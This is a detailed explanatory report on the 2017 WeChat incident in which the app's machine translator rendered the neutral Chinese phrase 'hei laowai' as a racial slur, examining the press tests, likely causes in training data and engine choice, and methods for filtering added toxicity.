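# The 2017 WeChat translation incident: how a neutral Chinese phrase came out as a racial slur

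## What happened in October 2017

On Wednesday 11 October 2017, Ann James, a Black American theatre director in Shanghai, read a WeChat translation of a colleague's message saying she was late. WeChat, a messaging app from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has a built-in translation feature, which had translated the Chinese phrase *hei laowai* (黑老外), meaning "black foreigner", as the N-word. Local English-language media reported the story within hours. WeChat apologised the same day and said it had fixed the problem, but Tencent has never published an explanation of the cause. Most of what the public knows of James's account comes from *WeChat Apologizes for Translating ‘Black Foreigner’ as N-Word*, which the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone published that evening after speaking to her.

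### The app and its translator

By 2017 people in China used WeChat to pay bills, read the news and run office group chats as well as to message friends. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* for the third quarter reported 980.0 million monthly users on 30 September across WeChat and Weixin, the edition for mainland China. Figures in press accounts of the incident ranged from 700 million, in the technology site Gizmodo, to an estimated 1 billion, in Sixth Tone. The low figure was well out of date, since Tencent had counted 846.1 million a year earlier. The high one was slightly early, because Tencent reported passing a billion only after Chinese New Year in 2018.

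By October 2017, WeChat's message translation was three years old. WeChat (2014) launched it on iPhones in version 5.3, for more than 80 languages. A user held a finger down on a message, tapped an arrow and chose "Translate". On Android phones, the translation then appeared under the original, separated by a line, according to NDTV's *WeChat for Android updated with message translation feature and more*. Users who read both languages could compare the two, but those who needed the feature to follow a conversation had to rely on the translation. The feature is still in the app, and WeChat (2025) extended it to recorded voice messages, which users first convert to text.

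In 2017 the translator ran on neural machine translation, which was then new in consumer products. Microsoft had moved all Chinese–English translation in its own apps and on Bing to neural networks only in April of that year (Microsoft, 2017). Such a system learns from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, rather than looking phrases up in a dictionary. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the human translation of each sentence becomes more probable. Given a new sentence, the network produces English one word at a time, assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step. The probability of an English sentence $y$ given a Chinese sentence $x$ is $p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid y_1, x) \times p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2, x)$ and so on to the last word, so each word depends on the whole Chinese sentence and on the English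 already produced. This usually helps with words whose translation depends on context, such as the Chinese verb *da* (打), which is "play" when followed by basketball and "make" when followed by a phone call. But it also leaves *hei laowai* with no fixed English equivalent inside the system. If the Chinese sentence ends in a word for lateness, that word can affect the noun the network produces for the person who is late.

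### Wednesday 11 October

James wrote to her Chinese colleagues in their WeChat group that morning to say she was running late. As usual, she typed in English and used the translator for the Chinese replies. eChinacities, a website for foreigners in China, gave one reply as 黑老外还是迟到, which is *hei laowai* followed by *haishi* ("still" or "all the same") and *chidao* ("be late"). According to Sixth Tone, James saw an English sentence saying that the N-word "is late". "I was just horrified," she told the site.

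James doubted that her colleague would use such a word, and a friend confirmed that the Chinese message contained only a neutral term. (The BBC's *WeChat translates 'black foreigner' into racial slur* describes the friend as a co-worker.) The colleague was shocked when she learned how her message had been translated. James reassured her that she knew the fault was "something in the programming", but she still wanted an explanation. "Why is that word even in the translator?" she asked Sixth Tone.

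James also posted about it on Moments, where WeChat users share updates with their contacts. That's Shanghai, an English-language city magazine, saw the post, tested the phrase and published the first report the same day, *WeChat in Racism Storm, Translates 'Black Foreigner' into N-Word* (That's, 2017). The magazine updated the story at 10.45pm to report that WeChat had removed the offensive translation and apologised through Sixth Tone.

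The exact time of the fix is less certain than that update suggests. Sixth Tone's staff still got the slur when they tested the app on Wednesday evening. The fix came after that test, but it may not have been in place by 10.45pm, because the update repeats WeChat's statement and describes no new test. The first sign of changed output from outside WeChat is in The Irish Times' *China’s WeChat app uses N-word to translate ‘black foreigner’*, in which Clifford Coonan wrote that by Friday the app appeared to be giving only the neutral expression.

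Accounts differ on the date. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the event to 10 October in *Incident 216*. The two earliest reports point to 11 October. That's Shanghai, in a story dated that day, wrote that James had posted "earlier today", and Sixth Tone dated her message to that Wednesday morning, the same day it ran its own test. Morning in Shanghai is the previous evening in the United States, which may explain the earlier date.

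Outlets also differ on the wording of the English sentence. Sixth Tone, the BBC and Gizmodo have "is late", while eChinacities and The Irish Times have "still late". The BBC and Gizmodo were retelling Sixth Tone, so their agreement with it adds little. The Chinese sentence contains *haishi*, so "still" would be the fuller translation, but a translation system can drop a word. "Is late" is better supported because it comes from the outlet that interviewed James on the day. In either case, the Chinese remark was a little reproachful, which is relevant to the tests.

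Two news reports got details wrong. The Independent's *WeChat translates 'black foreigner' into the N-word* calls Ann James "Ann Jones" in its subheading and "Ms Jones" twice in the text, though it uses the correct surname everywhere else. The Irish Times says she used the translator to send her own message, but by her account she wrote in English and translated only the replies.

### The tests

Two newsrooms tried the phrase for themselves on the Wednesday, both on Apple devices. Their results, with the later observation from The Irish Times, were these:

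| Who, and when | Gave "black foreigner" or "foreigner" | Gave the N-word | How regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| That's Shanghai, 11 October | Some sentences, including a birthday wish | Some sentences, particularly with a negative word such as "late" or "lazy" | "Sporadically" |
| Sixth Tone, evening of 11 October | Some sentences | Some sentences, for example with a negative adjective | Not stated |
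| The Irish Times, Friday of that week | The only output reported | None reported | Not stated |

The birthday wish comes from the BBC's description of the That's Shanghai tests, and "late" and "lazy" come from Sixth Tone's. The BBC described a more consistent pattern than That's Shanghai had reported, in which a happy sentence gave "black foreigner" and a sentence with a negative word gave the slur. That's Shanghai had written that the slur appeared sporadically, "in particular" beside a negative adjective, and Sixth Tone gave the negative adjective as an example of when it happened. Neither claimed that a negative word always produced the slur, or that only negative words did.

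Neither outlet published counts or a full list of the sentences it tried, so readers can't tell what "sporadically" meant. The same sentence may have come out differently on different attempts, or certain sentences may have come out badly every time, which would be a different fault. A birthday wish and a complaint about lateness also differ in grammar, length and occasion as well as mood. To show that negativity was responsible, a tester would have needed pairs of sentences identical except for "late" in one and "on time" in the other, each sent perhaps twenty times, with a tally. A second set using plain *laowai*, without *hei*, would have shown whether negative words led to ruder translations about foreigners in general or only about Black foreigners. The sentence was also not the only thing that varied, since That's Shanghai noticed that most of the neutral translations carried a credit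 to Microsoft's translator and the slurs carried none.

Two newsrooms reproduced the slur independently, on their own devices and with their own sentences, so the problem was not limited to James's phone or chat. Both also got harmless translations of the same phrase on the same day. The system often produced "black foreigner", which rules out the simplest explanation, a single bad dictionary entry that swapped one phrase for the other every time. Both newsrooms remarked on a link between the slur and negative words. That link is plausible, given how neural machine translation uses context, but the evidence for it is a handful of uncounted trials by journalists working to a deadline.

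### WeChat's statement

"We're very sorry for the inappropriate translation," a WeChat spokesperson told Sixth Tone, adding, "After receiving users' feedback, we immediately fixed the problem." The other outlets copied WeChat's response from Sixth Tone. The spokesperson also said that the app used neural machine translation and that WeChat was constantly refining the engine to give "more accurate, faithful, expressive, and elegant" results. The last three adjectives are a stock formula in China, taken from the standards of good translation that the translator Yan Fu set down in 1898, and they don't explain this error.

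Several newspapers reported that WeChat had blamed its algorithms, but the words they quote only loosely support this. The apology gives no cause, and the remark about neural machine translation describes the kind of system the app used, not what went wrong in it. (eChinacities misprinted the term as "neutral machine translation".) The spokesperson did not mention training data, the text from which the system had learned, or explain why only some sentences were affected or what the fix was. Engineers might have retrained the system or simply stopped it from producing one word, and users would have seen the same improvement either way.

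WeChat's claim that it fixed the problem "immediately" is hard to check, because nobody has reported when it first received a complaint. James saw the message in the morning, and the slur was still appearing in the evening. The fix was quick for a product with close to a billion users, but by then the translator had been producing the slur for at least most of a day. Nobody outside Tencent knows how long it had been doing so before that.

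### Whether *hei laowai* is neutral

The sources do not entirely agree that the Chinese phrase was harmless, as this account assumes. Sixth Tone calls it neutral, based on what James's friend said. eChinacities says that the phrase, like *laowai*, is usually neutral but can come across as a racial slur in a negative context, and suggests that this is why the translation of a sentence about lateness contained a slur. If that were right, the translator would have exaggerated a negative connotation that was already in the Chinese.

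There is decent evidence on how Chinese speakers regard the word *laowai* by itself. In *Who is a Laowai*, Mao (2015) asked 290 native speakers, about four-fifths of them in Jiangsu, the province next to Shanghai, to rate the word on a five-point scale from derogatory to complimentary. Of these, 253 chose the neutral midpoint, 25 the complimentary side and 12 the derogatory side. Speakers also freely form compounds with the word, such as *nülaowai* (female foreigner) and *xiaolaowai* (foreign child), which Mao lists. *Hei laowai* seems to be another such compound, though the survey did not ask about it.

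Mao also found that over 90% of respondents applied *laowai* to photographs of white Westerners, but only 44.8% applied it to a photograph of Black Americans. For Congolese and Kenyans, 29.4% preferred *heiren*, "black people". Many speakers therefore picture a *laowai* as white, and adding *hei* marks someone as an exception. This can be plain description, but it also brings a person's colour into a remark about her punctuality, and a listener might fairly mind that even if the speaker meant no offence.

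The people *laowai* refers to are more divided about the word than Mao's respondents, who use it. Yang Liu and Charles Self interviewed 35 Americans living in mainland China, some of them African American, for *American expatriates’ discomfort at becoming the other in mainland China*. They found that the discomfort came much less from the label itself than from how Chinese speakers used it, for instance to suggest that a foreigner could never understand China. In *Laowai*, an ethnography of Western expatriates in Shanghai, Foote (2017) reports that most of those he spoke to thought the word was neither good nor bad in itself and that its connotation depended on the speaker's intent. Mao also mentions a 2008 study of Chinese and foreign students by Zhang and Chen, which concluded that the term was slightly derogatory.

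eChinacities is therefore probably right that tone depends on context, but it offers no example of Chinese speakers hearing *hei laowai* as a slur, and the people closest to this message did not hear one. The friend who read it called the term neutral, and the colleague who wrote it was shocked by the English. Even a pointed *hei laowai*, said with a sigh about someone who is late again, is a long way from the N-word. Researchers on machine translation have a name for output of this kind, added toxicity: offensive language in a translation that has no counterpart in the source text.

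## The view that the training data were to blame

Tencent gave no cause, so reporters inferred one. They reasoned that the translator had learned from text in which people insult Black people in hostile sentences, so it repeated the insult when a message sounded hostile. Sixth Tone wrote more generally that translation apps follow existing usage "without a human filter" and risk picking up offensive associations. The BBC stated as fact that the software relies on context and therefore sometimes uses insulting phrases about negative events. Gizmodo gave the fullest explanation and the most careful, because it was conditional. It said that if the training text used phrases such as "black person" as slurs next to words such as "lazy" or "slow", the system would pick up the pattern and make it explicit.

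The three outlets inferred all of this. None had seen the training data or quoted anyone who had, though the BBC's sentence is easy to misread as something the company disclosed. The reporters relied on general knowledge of how such systems learn and on tests in which the slur seemed to appear beside negative words. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, and the mechanism they had in mind does exist.

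### How a word for lateness could change the noun

Neural translation predicts one word at a time. If the network has so far produced only "The" for the reply that eChinacities printed, 黑老外还是迟到, the next word has to stand for *hei laowai*, but its probability depends on the whole Chinese sentence, including *chidao*, "be late". The network has not yet produced the English word "late", so any push towards the slur in James's message probably came from *chidao*. In a phrase like "the lazy ...", the English adjective comes before the noun, so the adjective can also affect which noun the network chooses.

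The English words a translation system has already produced can strongly influence the next one. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a system from Meta for about 200 languages, includes a Wolof sentence about biological clocks that the system turned into one about "self-absorbed idiots". By the researchers' measure, the preceding English words, mainly "self-absorbed", accounted for 65% of the influence on "idiots", and the Wolof sentence for 35%. In a comment on *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), a post on the blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that word sequences that are frequent in the target language strongly influence the output whatever the source sentence contains. So English text in which the slur often follows "lazy" could add to the problem even if nobody had ever paired the slur with a Chinese phrase.

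A translation system can exaggerate a modest pattern in its training data, as an invented example shows. Suppose a parallel corpus contains 100 sentence pairs about Black people. Eighty are neutral in tone, and 2 of those have the slur on the English side. Twenty are hostile, and 12 of those have it. The slur therefore appears in $2/80 = 2.5\%$ of neutral sentences and $12/20 = 60\%$ of hostile ones, and a network that learned these pairs well would assign it roughly those probabilities. If the system always outputs the most likely word, it uses the slur in every hostile sentence and in no neutral one.

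The slur appears in only 14 of the 100 pairs, so the system produces it only because it takes context into account. The output is also more extreme than the data, since the people in this example used the slur in 60% of hostile sentences and the system uses it in all of them. Even a 40% share would be enough if the other hostile pairs were split evenly between "black man", "black guy" and "foreigner", because the slur would still be the most common translation.

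Real sentences don't divide neatly into two groups. A network's translation depends on every word, so a complaint about lateness might be enough to produce the slur in one sentence and not quite enough in another. The slur would then seem sporadic to a journalist who tried a handful of messages.

### Ways into the training data

Each of these explanations requires the training corpus to have paired the English slur with Chinese resembling *hei laowai*. Nobody outside Tencent knows what was in the corpus, so all of them are hypotheses.

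The system may have carried the slur over from Chinese insults that contain the character 黑 (*hei*, "black"), such as *heigui* (黑鬼, "black devil"), which a human translator might well render as the N-word. *Hei laowai* is much rarer than *heiren*, the ordinary term for "black person", so the network probably had few examples of it and would have had to rely on its parts. In a sentence with a hostile word, a 黑 that refers to a person might then have been similar enough to *heigui* to produce the same translation.

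Older Chinese translation software made a similar mistake with the character 干. Mair (2007), in *The Etiology and Elaboration of a Flagrant Mistranslation*, traced the obscenities on English signs in Chinese shops and restaurants to software from the Beijing company Kingsoft. The simplified character can mean "dry" or "do", among other things, and it also has a vulgar sexual sense. In 2003 a user of a Chinese message board reported that the software translated "What do you want to do?" with the vulgar sense, and shops were labelling their dried foods the same way. This is a documented case of software applying a character's offensive meaning to its harmless uses, but the parallel is loose. 干 is used to write several different words and the software picked the wrong one, whereas 黑 means "black" in both *heigui* and *hei laowai*.

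Another hypothesis is a bad dictionary entry, for which Kingsoft also supplies the precedent. In April 2007 a family in Toronto found the N-word, followed by "brown", on the label of their new sofa. The Register's *Chinese translation software blamed in racist sofa outrage* (2007), relaying an Associated Press story, quotes Kingsoft product manager Huang Luoyi as saying the company had taken the definition from a Chinese–English dictionary it had been using for ten years. According to Snopes' *Racist Product Color Descriptions* (2007), an older version of the program gave the phrase when someone typed the Chinese for "dark brown", but the 2007 version did not. Popken (2007), on the consumer site Consumerist, added that the newer version still turned the English slur into the Chinese for "dark brown", so the correction seems to have covered only translation from Chinese to English.

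The dictionary probably took the phrase from real English usage. Snopes found it as an ordinary colour name in a 1915 British magazine, and as late as 1973 The Times of London mentioned it as the former name of an autumn shade. The phrase remained in a Chinese reference work after it had become unprintable in English, and from there it got into software.

Something similar could have happened at Tencent, since developers sometimes add dictionary entries to a parallel corpus as very short sentence pairs. But because such an entry has no context, it would make the slur somewhat more probable in every sentence, including birthday wishes, and would not by itself explain the link with negative words.

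Film subtitles would explain that link better. Suppose a character in an American film uses the N-word when complaining that a man is late again, and the Chinese subtitler softens it to "the black guy". Developers usually use a parallel corpus to train translation in both directions, so the same pair would also train a network to translate a neutral Chinese phrase in an irritable sentence as the N-word. Because film characters mostly use the slur in anger or contempt, most of these pairs would contain hostile sentences.

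Softening of this kind is common in subtitles. Ghiselli (2024), in *A quantitative analysis of racist epithets referring to Italians and their translations*, uses the term "de-swearing" for a translation that keeps the reference but drops the insult, as when "Eyeties" becomes *gli italiani*. She took her examples from OpenSubtitles, a large, free, multilingual collection of subtitles that anyone can add to. She also cites an earlier study of the collection, in which Spanish subtitles omitted or softened two common English swearwords 43% of the time. *Dealing with the N-word in Dubbing and Subtitling* (2017) examines the Spanish versions of the film *Django Unchained* and attributes the translators' usual choice partly to self-censorship.

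*Multiple Causality of Differences in Taboo Translation of Blockbuster Films* (He, 2018) compared 51 English films with two Chinese versions of each and also identified a norm of toning down swearing in the official dubbing. But the other version was by fans, who had criticised the professionals for translating taboo words inaccurately. Fan subtitles may therefore soften swearing less, and they are more likely to end up in a free online collection.

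There is also direct evidence that such pairs get into training data. *No Language Left Behind* counted offensive words in its parallel corpora and found that OpenSubtitles was among the worst in several languages. In a sample of the suspect pairs, many had offensive words on only one side, mostly because the other side omitted them and sometimes because it toned them down. The paper warned that training on these pairs can lead a system to add offensive language that is not in the source.

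If subtitles were the source, the reporters' account of a machine that learned the slur from people's hostility to Black people would need some correction. A subtitle corpus could produce the same output if a racist villain used the slur in the English script and the translator replaced it with a neutral Chinese phrase. *Django Unchained* is a film about slavery with a Black hero, but if its Chinese subtitles were softened in this way, a system trained to translate them back into English could learn to render the neutral phrase as the slur.

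The newsrooms could also have tested the hypotheses against each other while the fault was live. If softened subtitles were the cause, the fault should have affected the ordinary word *heiren* at least as much as *hei laowai*, because *heiren* is more likely to appear in a subtitle. A bad dictionary entry should have produced the slur when a user sent *hei laowai* on its own. Neither That's Shanghai nor Sixth Tone reported trying *heiren*.

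### A controlled test on a later system

Nobody outside Tencent can rerun the 2017 translator. The nearest thing to a controlled experiment is *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), in which Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues tested Meta's system from *No Language Left Behind*. They translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages, having built the sentences by inserting nearly 600 descriptions of people into templates ("I am a disabled parent"). They then searched the translations for words on a list of offensive terms in each language. The same method found no offensive words in the English originals, so any found in a translation counted as added toxicity.

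The rate ranged from 0% to 5% depending on the language, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. The 5% maximum is partly artificial, because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates, judging their word lists to be faulty. Templates that expressed hate, such as "I hate ..." or "I think ... are the worst", were the most likely to produce offensive translations. "Black" was among the descriptions that often produced them, and Costa-jussà and colleagues suggested that racist colour associations were perhaps responsible.

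This resembles what James and the newsrooms saw, because the same description of a person got a worse translation in a hostile sentence. The match is imperfect, though, because templates that expressed love also produced more offensive output than neutral ones. Strong feeling of either kind therefore seems to matter, whereas the reporters' account depends on hostility. Also, in about 17% of the offensive translations, the bad word corresponded to part of the template, usually "worst", and not to the name of the group. In about 76%, it corresponded to the description of the person, as in WeChat's case.

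Costa-jussà and colleagues also asked where the offensive words came from. They distinguished mistranslation, in which a harmless source word becomes an offensive one, from hallucination, in which the offensive word corresponds to nothing in the source. In one mistranslation, the English "gangly" became a Catalan insult meaning roughly "bastard". To tell the two apart, they used a method that divides the influence on each output word among the words of the source sentence and the output words before it. The source words' combined share is the source contribution, and they treated anything under 40% as a sign of probable hallucination.

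Of the offensive words that corresponded to a description, 45.6% had a source contribution above 40%, which suggests that mistranslation causes much of the problem and hallucination causes some of it. But the measure is crude, because only 54.8% of inoffensive words passed the same threshold, so nearly half of the harmless output would also count as probable hallucination. The average source contribution was almost identical, at 40.1% for offensive words and 40.7% for inoffensive ones.

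WeChat's error looks like a mistranslation rather than a hallucination, since the slur stood exactly where "black foreigner" should have been. Hallucination is also unlikely between Chinese and English. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that systems like Meta's almost never hallucinated when translating between English and languages with plentiful training data, and that offensive hallucinations occurred almost only in languages with little. WeChat's 2017 translator may have been less reliable than those systems, but nothing in the reports suggests that its output was unrelated to the Chinese sentence.

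The best support for blaming the data is in an appendix to the 2022 study. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small systems to translate from English into eight languages, with and without the sentence pairs in which one side had more offensive words than the other. Removing those pairs cut the number of offensive words they detected by at least 81% in every language, and from 101 to 1 in simplified Chinese, while translation quality barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data themselves.

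It is uncertain how far this carries over to WeChat, because all of those translations were from English, whereas James was reading Chinese translated into English. *No Language Left Behind* includes a similar filtering test in which five of the systems translated into English, but they produced only 13 offensive words before filtering and 11 after, too few to show whether filtering helped. Word lists also miss insults that aren't on them and flag words that are harmless in context. In the main experiment, the list flagged 49 translations into simplified Chinese, and a native speaker judged 29 of them innocent, leaving 20 out of nearly half a million. Even *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which scored toxicity with a model instead of a list, flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations.

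### What Tencent's data would have to show

The training data are the most plausible explanation for why the slur appeared in some sentences and not others. This explanation fits the one pattern that both newsrooms noticed, and it relies only on known behavior of neural translators. It remains unconfirmed because Tencent never released the data. It is also incomplete, since Microsoft's translator, another neural system, gave neutral English for the same phrases.

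Someone with access to Tencent's training data could check this fairly quickly. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reports that different systems kept producing the same offensive sentences, and that a search of the web text used for training found those sentences word for word. At Tencent, the search would be for sentence pairs with *heiren*, *hei laowai* or a similar neutral phrase in the Chinese and the N-word in the English. Such pairs would explain why the slur appeared in a complaint about lateness but not in a birthday wish only if the slur's share were clearly higher in hostile sentences than in neutral ones, as in the invented example.

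If the training data contained no such pairs, the simple version of the account would be wrong, and suspicion would shift to *heigui* or to the English text alone. If they did, the decisive test would be to remove the pairs, retrain the system and send it 黑老外还是迟到 again.

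## The view that the company's choices were to blame

James asked Sixth Tone, "Why is that word even in the translator?" A translator's English vocabulary comes from its training text, and it needs the slur to translate a novel or a news report that contains it. But the question also applies to Tencent, where someone chose the engine and released it with nothing to stop the N-word from reaching a woman whose colleague had written no such thing. On this view, the company let through a slur that the training data had made likely. WeChat removed the word within hours, or a couple of days at most, after users complained.

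Part of this argument can be made without inside knowledge of the company. If WeChat had used a working blocklist that included the N-word, neither James nor the two newsrooms could have seen the word. It would be among the first entries on any such list for English. Nobody would have had to foresee trouble with *hei laowai* or with complaints about lateness, because a blocklist catches the offensive word whatever sentence triggers it.

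Tencent had also recently seen that software that generates text can embarrass its owner. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had taken two rogue chatbots offline at the start of August, about ten weeks before James's message. In the company's defence, hardly anyone was testing translators for slurs in 2017, and Meta's large-scale measurements of added toxicity came only in 2022. This is a fair answer to the charge that Tencent tested less than its competitors, but a weaker excuse for having no word filter, since word filters are much older and simpler than neural translation.

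### Two engines

That's Shanghai noticed that WeChat credited Microsoft Translator for most of the neutral translations but named no provider for the slurs. This is the best evidence about the engine. Microsoft's *Community, social, and gaming*, an undated marketing page, lists WeChat among the companies that used its translator for text written by users. WeChat therefore seems to have had at least two engines, and the slur seems to have come from the one it did not name.

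The magazine then entered the same phrases in Bing Translator and in Microsoft's neural system, and both gave neutral English. Microsoft had switched Bing to neural networks in April 2017, so neural design alone does not explain the slur. Microsoft may have used cleaner training data or filtered its output, though nobody has reported which, and Tencent could have done either.

The translations in WeChat that were credited to Microsoft are weaker evidence than the Bing test. Microsoft (2017) made neural translation the default for outside developers' Chinese requests only on 15 November, a month after the incident. Before that, developers had to request it by naming a special category. Unless WeChat had done so, its Microsoft translations came from the older statistical system, which used only a few neighbouring words as context. A word for lateness would have been less likely to change how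 that system translated the noun, regardless of how clean its data was.

Having two engines also makes the link between the slur and negative words harder to interpret. That's Shanghai wrote that the provider varied with the context of the phrase, but nobody outside Tencent knows how WeChat chose an engine for each message. If it sent complaints to the unnamed engine more often than birthday wishes, testers would have seen the slur mostly beside negative words even if that engine used it regardless of tone. However, Microsoft's name appeared on most but not all of the neutral translations, so the unnamed engine probably produced some harmless ones too, which counts against this explanation. A separate tally for each engine would have settled whether tone affected the translation.

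### Tencent's own translator

The obvious candidate for the unnamed engine is Fanyijun ("Mr Translate"), which Tencent launched on 12 July 2017. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, described it as Tencent's first voice translation software to use in-house AI technology. In Yicai Global's trial, Fanyijun recognised more than 90% of Chinese words when translating into English, but it could only spell out fashionable expressions in the Roman alphabet. The product team was still improving it.

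Slator (2018), a trade publication for the translation industry, reported in April 2018 that Fanyijun was already powering WeChat's in-app translator, but did not say when this began. The WeChat spokesperson's remark in October 2017 about constantly refining the engine also fits an in-house system better than one licensed from Microsoft, though this is weak evidence. Fanyijun or a closely related system probably produced the slur, but no source confirms that WeChat was using it on 11 October.

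If Fanyijun produced the slur, Tencent's decision looks worse. WeChat already had access to an engine that gave acceptable English for these phrases, but it sent some messages to a three-month-old one instead. Tencent may have had ordinary reasons for this, such as cost or a wish to keep private messages on its own servers. Those reasons would justify building an engine, but not releasing it without a filter.

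Slator was writing about a different embarrassment. Tencent had used its engine for live translation at the Boao Forum, a conference of political and business leaders. The engine repeated certain words needlessly, and users shared screenshots. A Tencent spokesperson admitted that the system "did make errors". Repetition was also one of the two faults that WeChat's engineers were learning to detect automatically that year.

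### What WeChat's engineers checked in 2018

*Testing Untestable Neural Machine Translation* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how WeChat looked for bad translations in live use. Five of the nine authors worked at Tencent. The paper is evidence of the company's testing in the year after the incident, but it does not describe the translator James used.

Developers usually test a translation system by comparing its output with a human translation of the same text. A message that someone has just sent has no human translation, so the engineers relied on a rough rule that each word in the original should have one counterpart in the translation. They wrote one check for missing words and another for repeated ones.

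The missing-word check depends on a dictionary that the engineers' software built from parallel corpora. It scores each pairing of a Chinese word $s$ with an English word $d$ by how often the two turn up in the same sentence pair:

$$\text{Rel}(s,d) = \frac{n_{sd}}{\sqrt{n_s \, n_d}}$$

$n_{sd}$ is the number of sentence pairs that contain both words, and $n_s$ and $n_d$ are the numbers that contain each word. In the paper's experiments, the ten highest-scoring English words counted as valid translations of a Chinese word. If none of the ten appeared in the output, the check flagged a missing word. It skipped words that human translators often leave without an obvious counterpart, usually those that failed the check in more than 20% of the training pairs. The repeated-word check flagged any English word, except common ones such as "the", that occurred several times close together without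 enough source words to account for the repetition.

The checks handled about 12 million distinct translations a day. Over six months, the share of Chinese-to-English translations they flagged fell from 8.2% to 4.2%. But these percentages only count flags, and the missing-word check was often wrong. In a sample of 300 conversational sentences translated from Chinese, people found 37 with something missing. The check caught about 18 of those and wrongly flagged about 42 others, based on the precision and recall that Zheng and colleagues report.

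The repeated-word check would have passed the sentence James received, because the slur appeared only once. The missing-word check might have caught it, more or less by accident, because the English contained neither "black" nor "foreigner" and so should have had no counterpart for 黑 (*hei*) or 老外 (*laowai*). But the check's dictionary came from the same kind of data as the translator. If enough sentence pairs matched *laowai* or *hei* with the slur, the slur could have been among the ten translations listed as valid. The lists were loose enough to allow this, since the one for 桌 ("table" or "desk") included "coffee" and "breakfast". The check might also have skipped *hei* because it has so many senses.

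Neither check looks for offensive words, so even if one had caught the slur, it would have flagged only a missing word, as it would if a translation had left out "desk". The engineers could respond to a flag by switching to a backup model, which might have spared the user the slur without anyone at WeChat learning of it. The paper covers only one method, so WeChat may have had other tests by then, but nothing in the paper suggests that the incident had made slurs a testing priority.

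### Three ways to remove the word

The most thorough remedy is to delete training pairs that have offensive words on one side only, as *No Language Left Behind* did. This deals with the cause if the cause is in the data. But developers then have to retrain the whole system, which is slow and expensive, according to *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023). WeChat is therefore unlikely to have done this by the Wednesday night.

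A blocklist takes minutes to set up. At each step of the translation, the software sets the slur's probability to zero and scales up the rest, so every other word $w$ gets the probability $p(w)/(1 - p(\text{slur}))$. If the network had given the slur 0.5, "black" 0.3 and "foreigner" 0.2, the last two would rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the sentence would probably continue with "black". The remaining candidates keep their order, so the quality of the result depends on the network's second choice.

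When a word is banned, the translator's second choice is sometimes another insult. Costa-jussà and Dale's team found a Catalan translation in which their software banned one vulgar word and the system used a slightly milder one, *porqueria*. A banned word can also return, because neural translators often build words out of fragments. A ban on *por* + *quer* + *ia* does not stop the system from assembling the same word from different pieces, so a developer who bans a slur has to allow for the other ways of building it.

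The team's own method, MinTox, is a blocklist that takes the source sentence into account. The software translates the sentence normally and checks the result against a list of offensive words. If it finds one, it checks the source sentence in the same way. If the source contains none, the software translates the sentence again with the offending word banned; otherwise, it keeps the first translation.

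On a general test set of translations from English into 164 languages, MinTox cut the share containing a listed word from 0.592% to 0.033%. The average quality score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 17.96 to 17.29. A separate speech test is closer to WeChat's case because the output was English text. For the 19 source languages in which the original system had added offensive words, the share fell from 0.223% to 0.014% and the quality score did not change. The second attempt can also be more accurate than the first. The system first translated "I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish with *estúpida* ("stupid"), but when that word was banned, it correctly used *robusta*.

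MinTox appeared six years after the incident, but Tencent could have built something similar in 2017, because the method needs only two word lists and a second attempt at the translation. WeChat never said which fix it used. Gizmodo wrote that the company was retooling the service, although the apology it quoted does not mention this. The speed of the repair is consistent with a blocklist, a rule that sent every message containing *hei laowai* to Microsoft, or a fixed translation for that one phrase. With either of the last two, the slur could still have appeared in translations of other phrases.

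### Translating texts that do contain the slur

A blanket ban would hide racial slurs that do appear in Chinese messages. If James's colleague had written *heigui*, a translator with such a ban might have given her "the black person is late", and she would have gone on trusting someone who had insulted her. A moderator reviewing abuse or a journalist quoting it would also get an inaccurate translation. Someone in James's position can tell from a translation whether a colleague insulted her only if a slur in the English reliably means there was one in the Chinese.

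This is a good argument against banning the word everywhere, but it doesn't justify what WeChat released. A conditional ban handles both messages, provided that *heigui* is on the Chinese list and *hei laowai* is not. The software translates the harmless message again without the slur and keeps the slur in the insulting one. Replacing the slur with asterisks would have spared James the word but still suggested that her colleague had sworn at her, so the software needs to check the Chinese.

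The conditional ban would fail when people insulted someone with a new coinage or a pun that was on no list. The software would then treat the source as clean and soften a real insult. Even so, this imperfect filter would have been better for a messaging app than none, because the remaining error would occur only when the list had missed an insult. Without the filter, an ordinary remark about a Black foreigner was enough to cause the error James met.

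### Later systems

Added toxicity is now rare in the best-documented translators. *Omnilingual MT*, which Meta's researchers published in March 2026, compares four systems using a model that scores how offensive a text is. The researchers flagged a translation when it scored higher than the source by more than a set margin and had at least a 20% probability of being toxic. They chose a margin that about 5% of harmless pairs would exceed, so some of the flags are false alarms.

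Averaged over 207 languages, between 0.25% and 1.10% of translations into English were flagged, compared with less than 0.1% of translations out of English. The two systems that use a single network, as chatbots do, had lower rates into English (0.25% and 0.52%) than the two that read the source with one network and write the translation with another (0.69% and 1.10%). But the researchers warn that the test sentences, which were professionally written and inoffensive, may be poor at provoking the problem. In a popular app making 12 million translations a day, even a rate of 0.1% would mean 12,000 bad ones.

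*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Mao Zheng, Zheng Li, Bingxin Qu and colleagues, 2025), a recent paper from Tencent, reports no test for slurs. It describes a translation model for 33 languages which, with a companion model, came first in 30 of 31 language pairs at that year's WMT, the field's annual competition. The team measured quality with two automatic scores and with human ratings of accuracy, fluency and idiom. Their filter on the general training text could exclude unwanted subjects, such as gambling and advertising. They drew sentence pairs from public collections and filtered them by estimated translation quality, but the report does not mention filtering them for offensive words. Tencent may test for slurs without publishing the results, and the report does not say whether WeChat uses the model.

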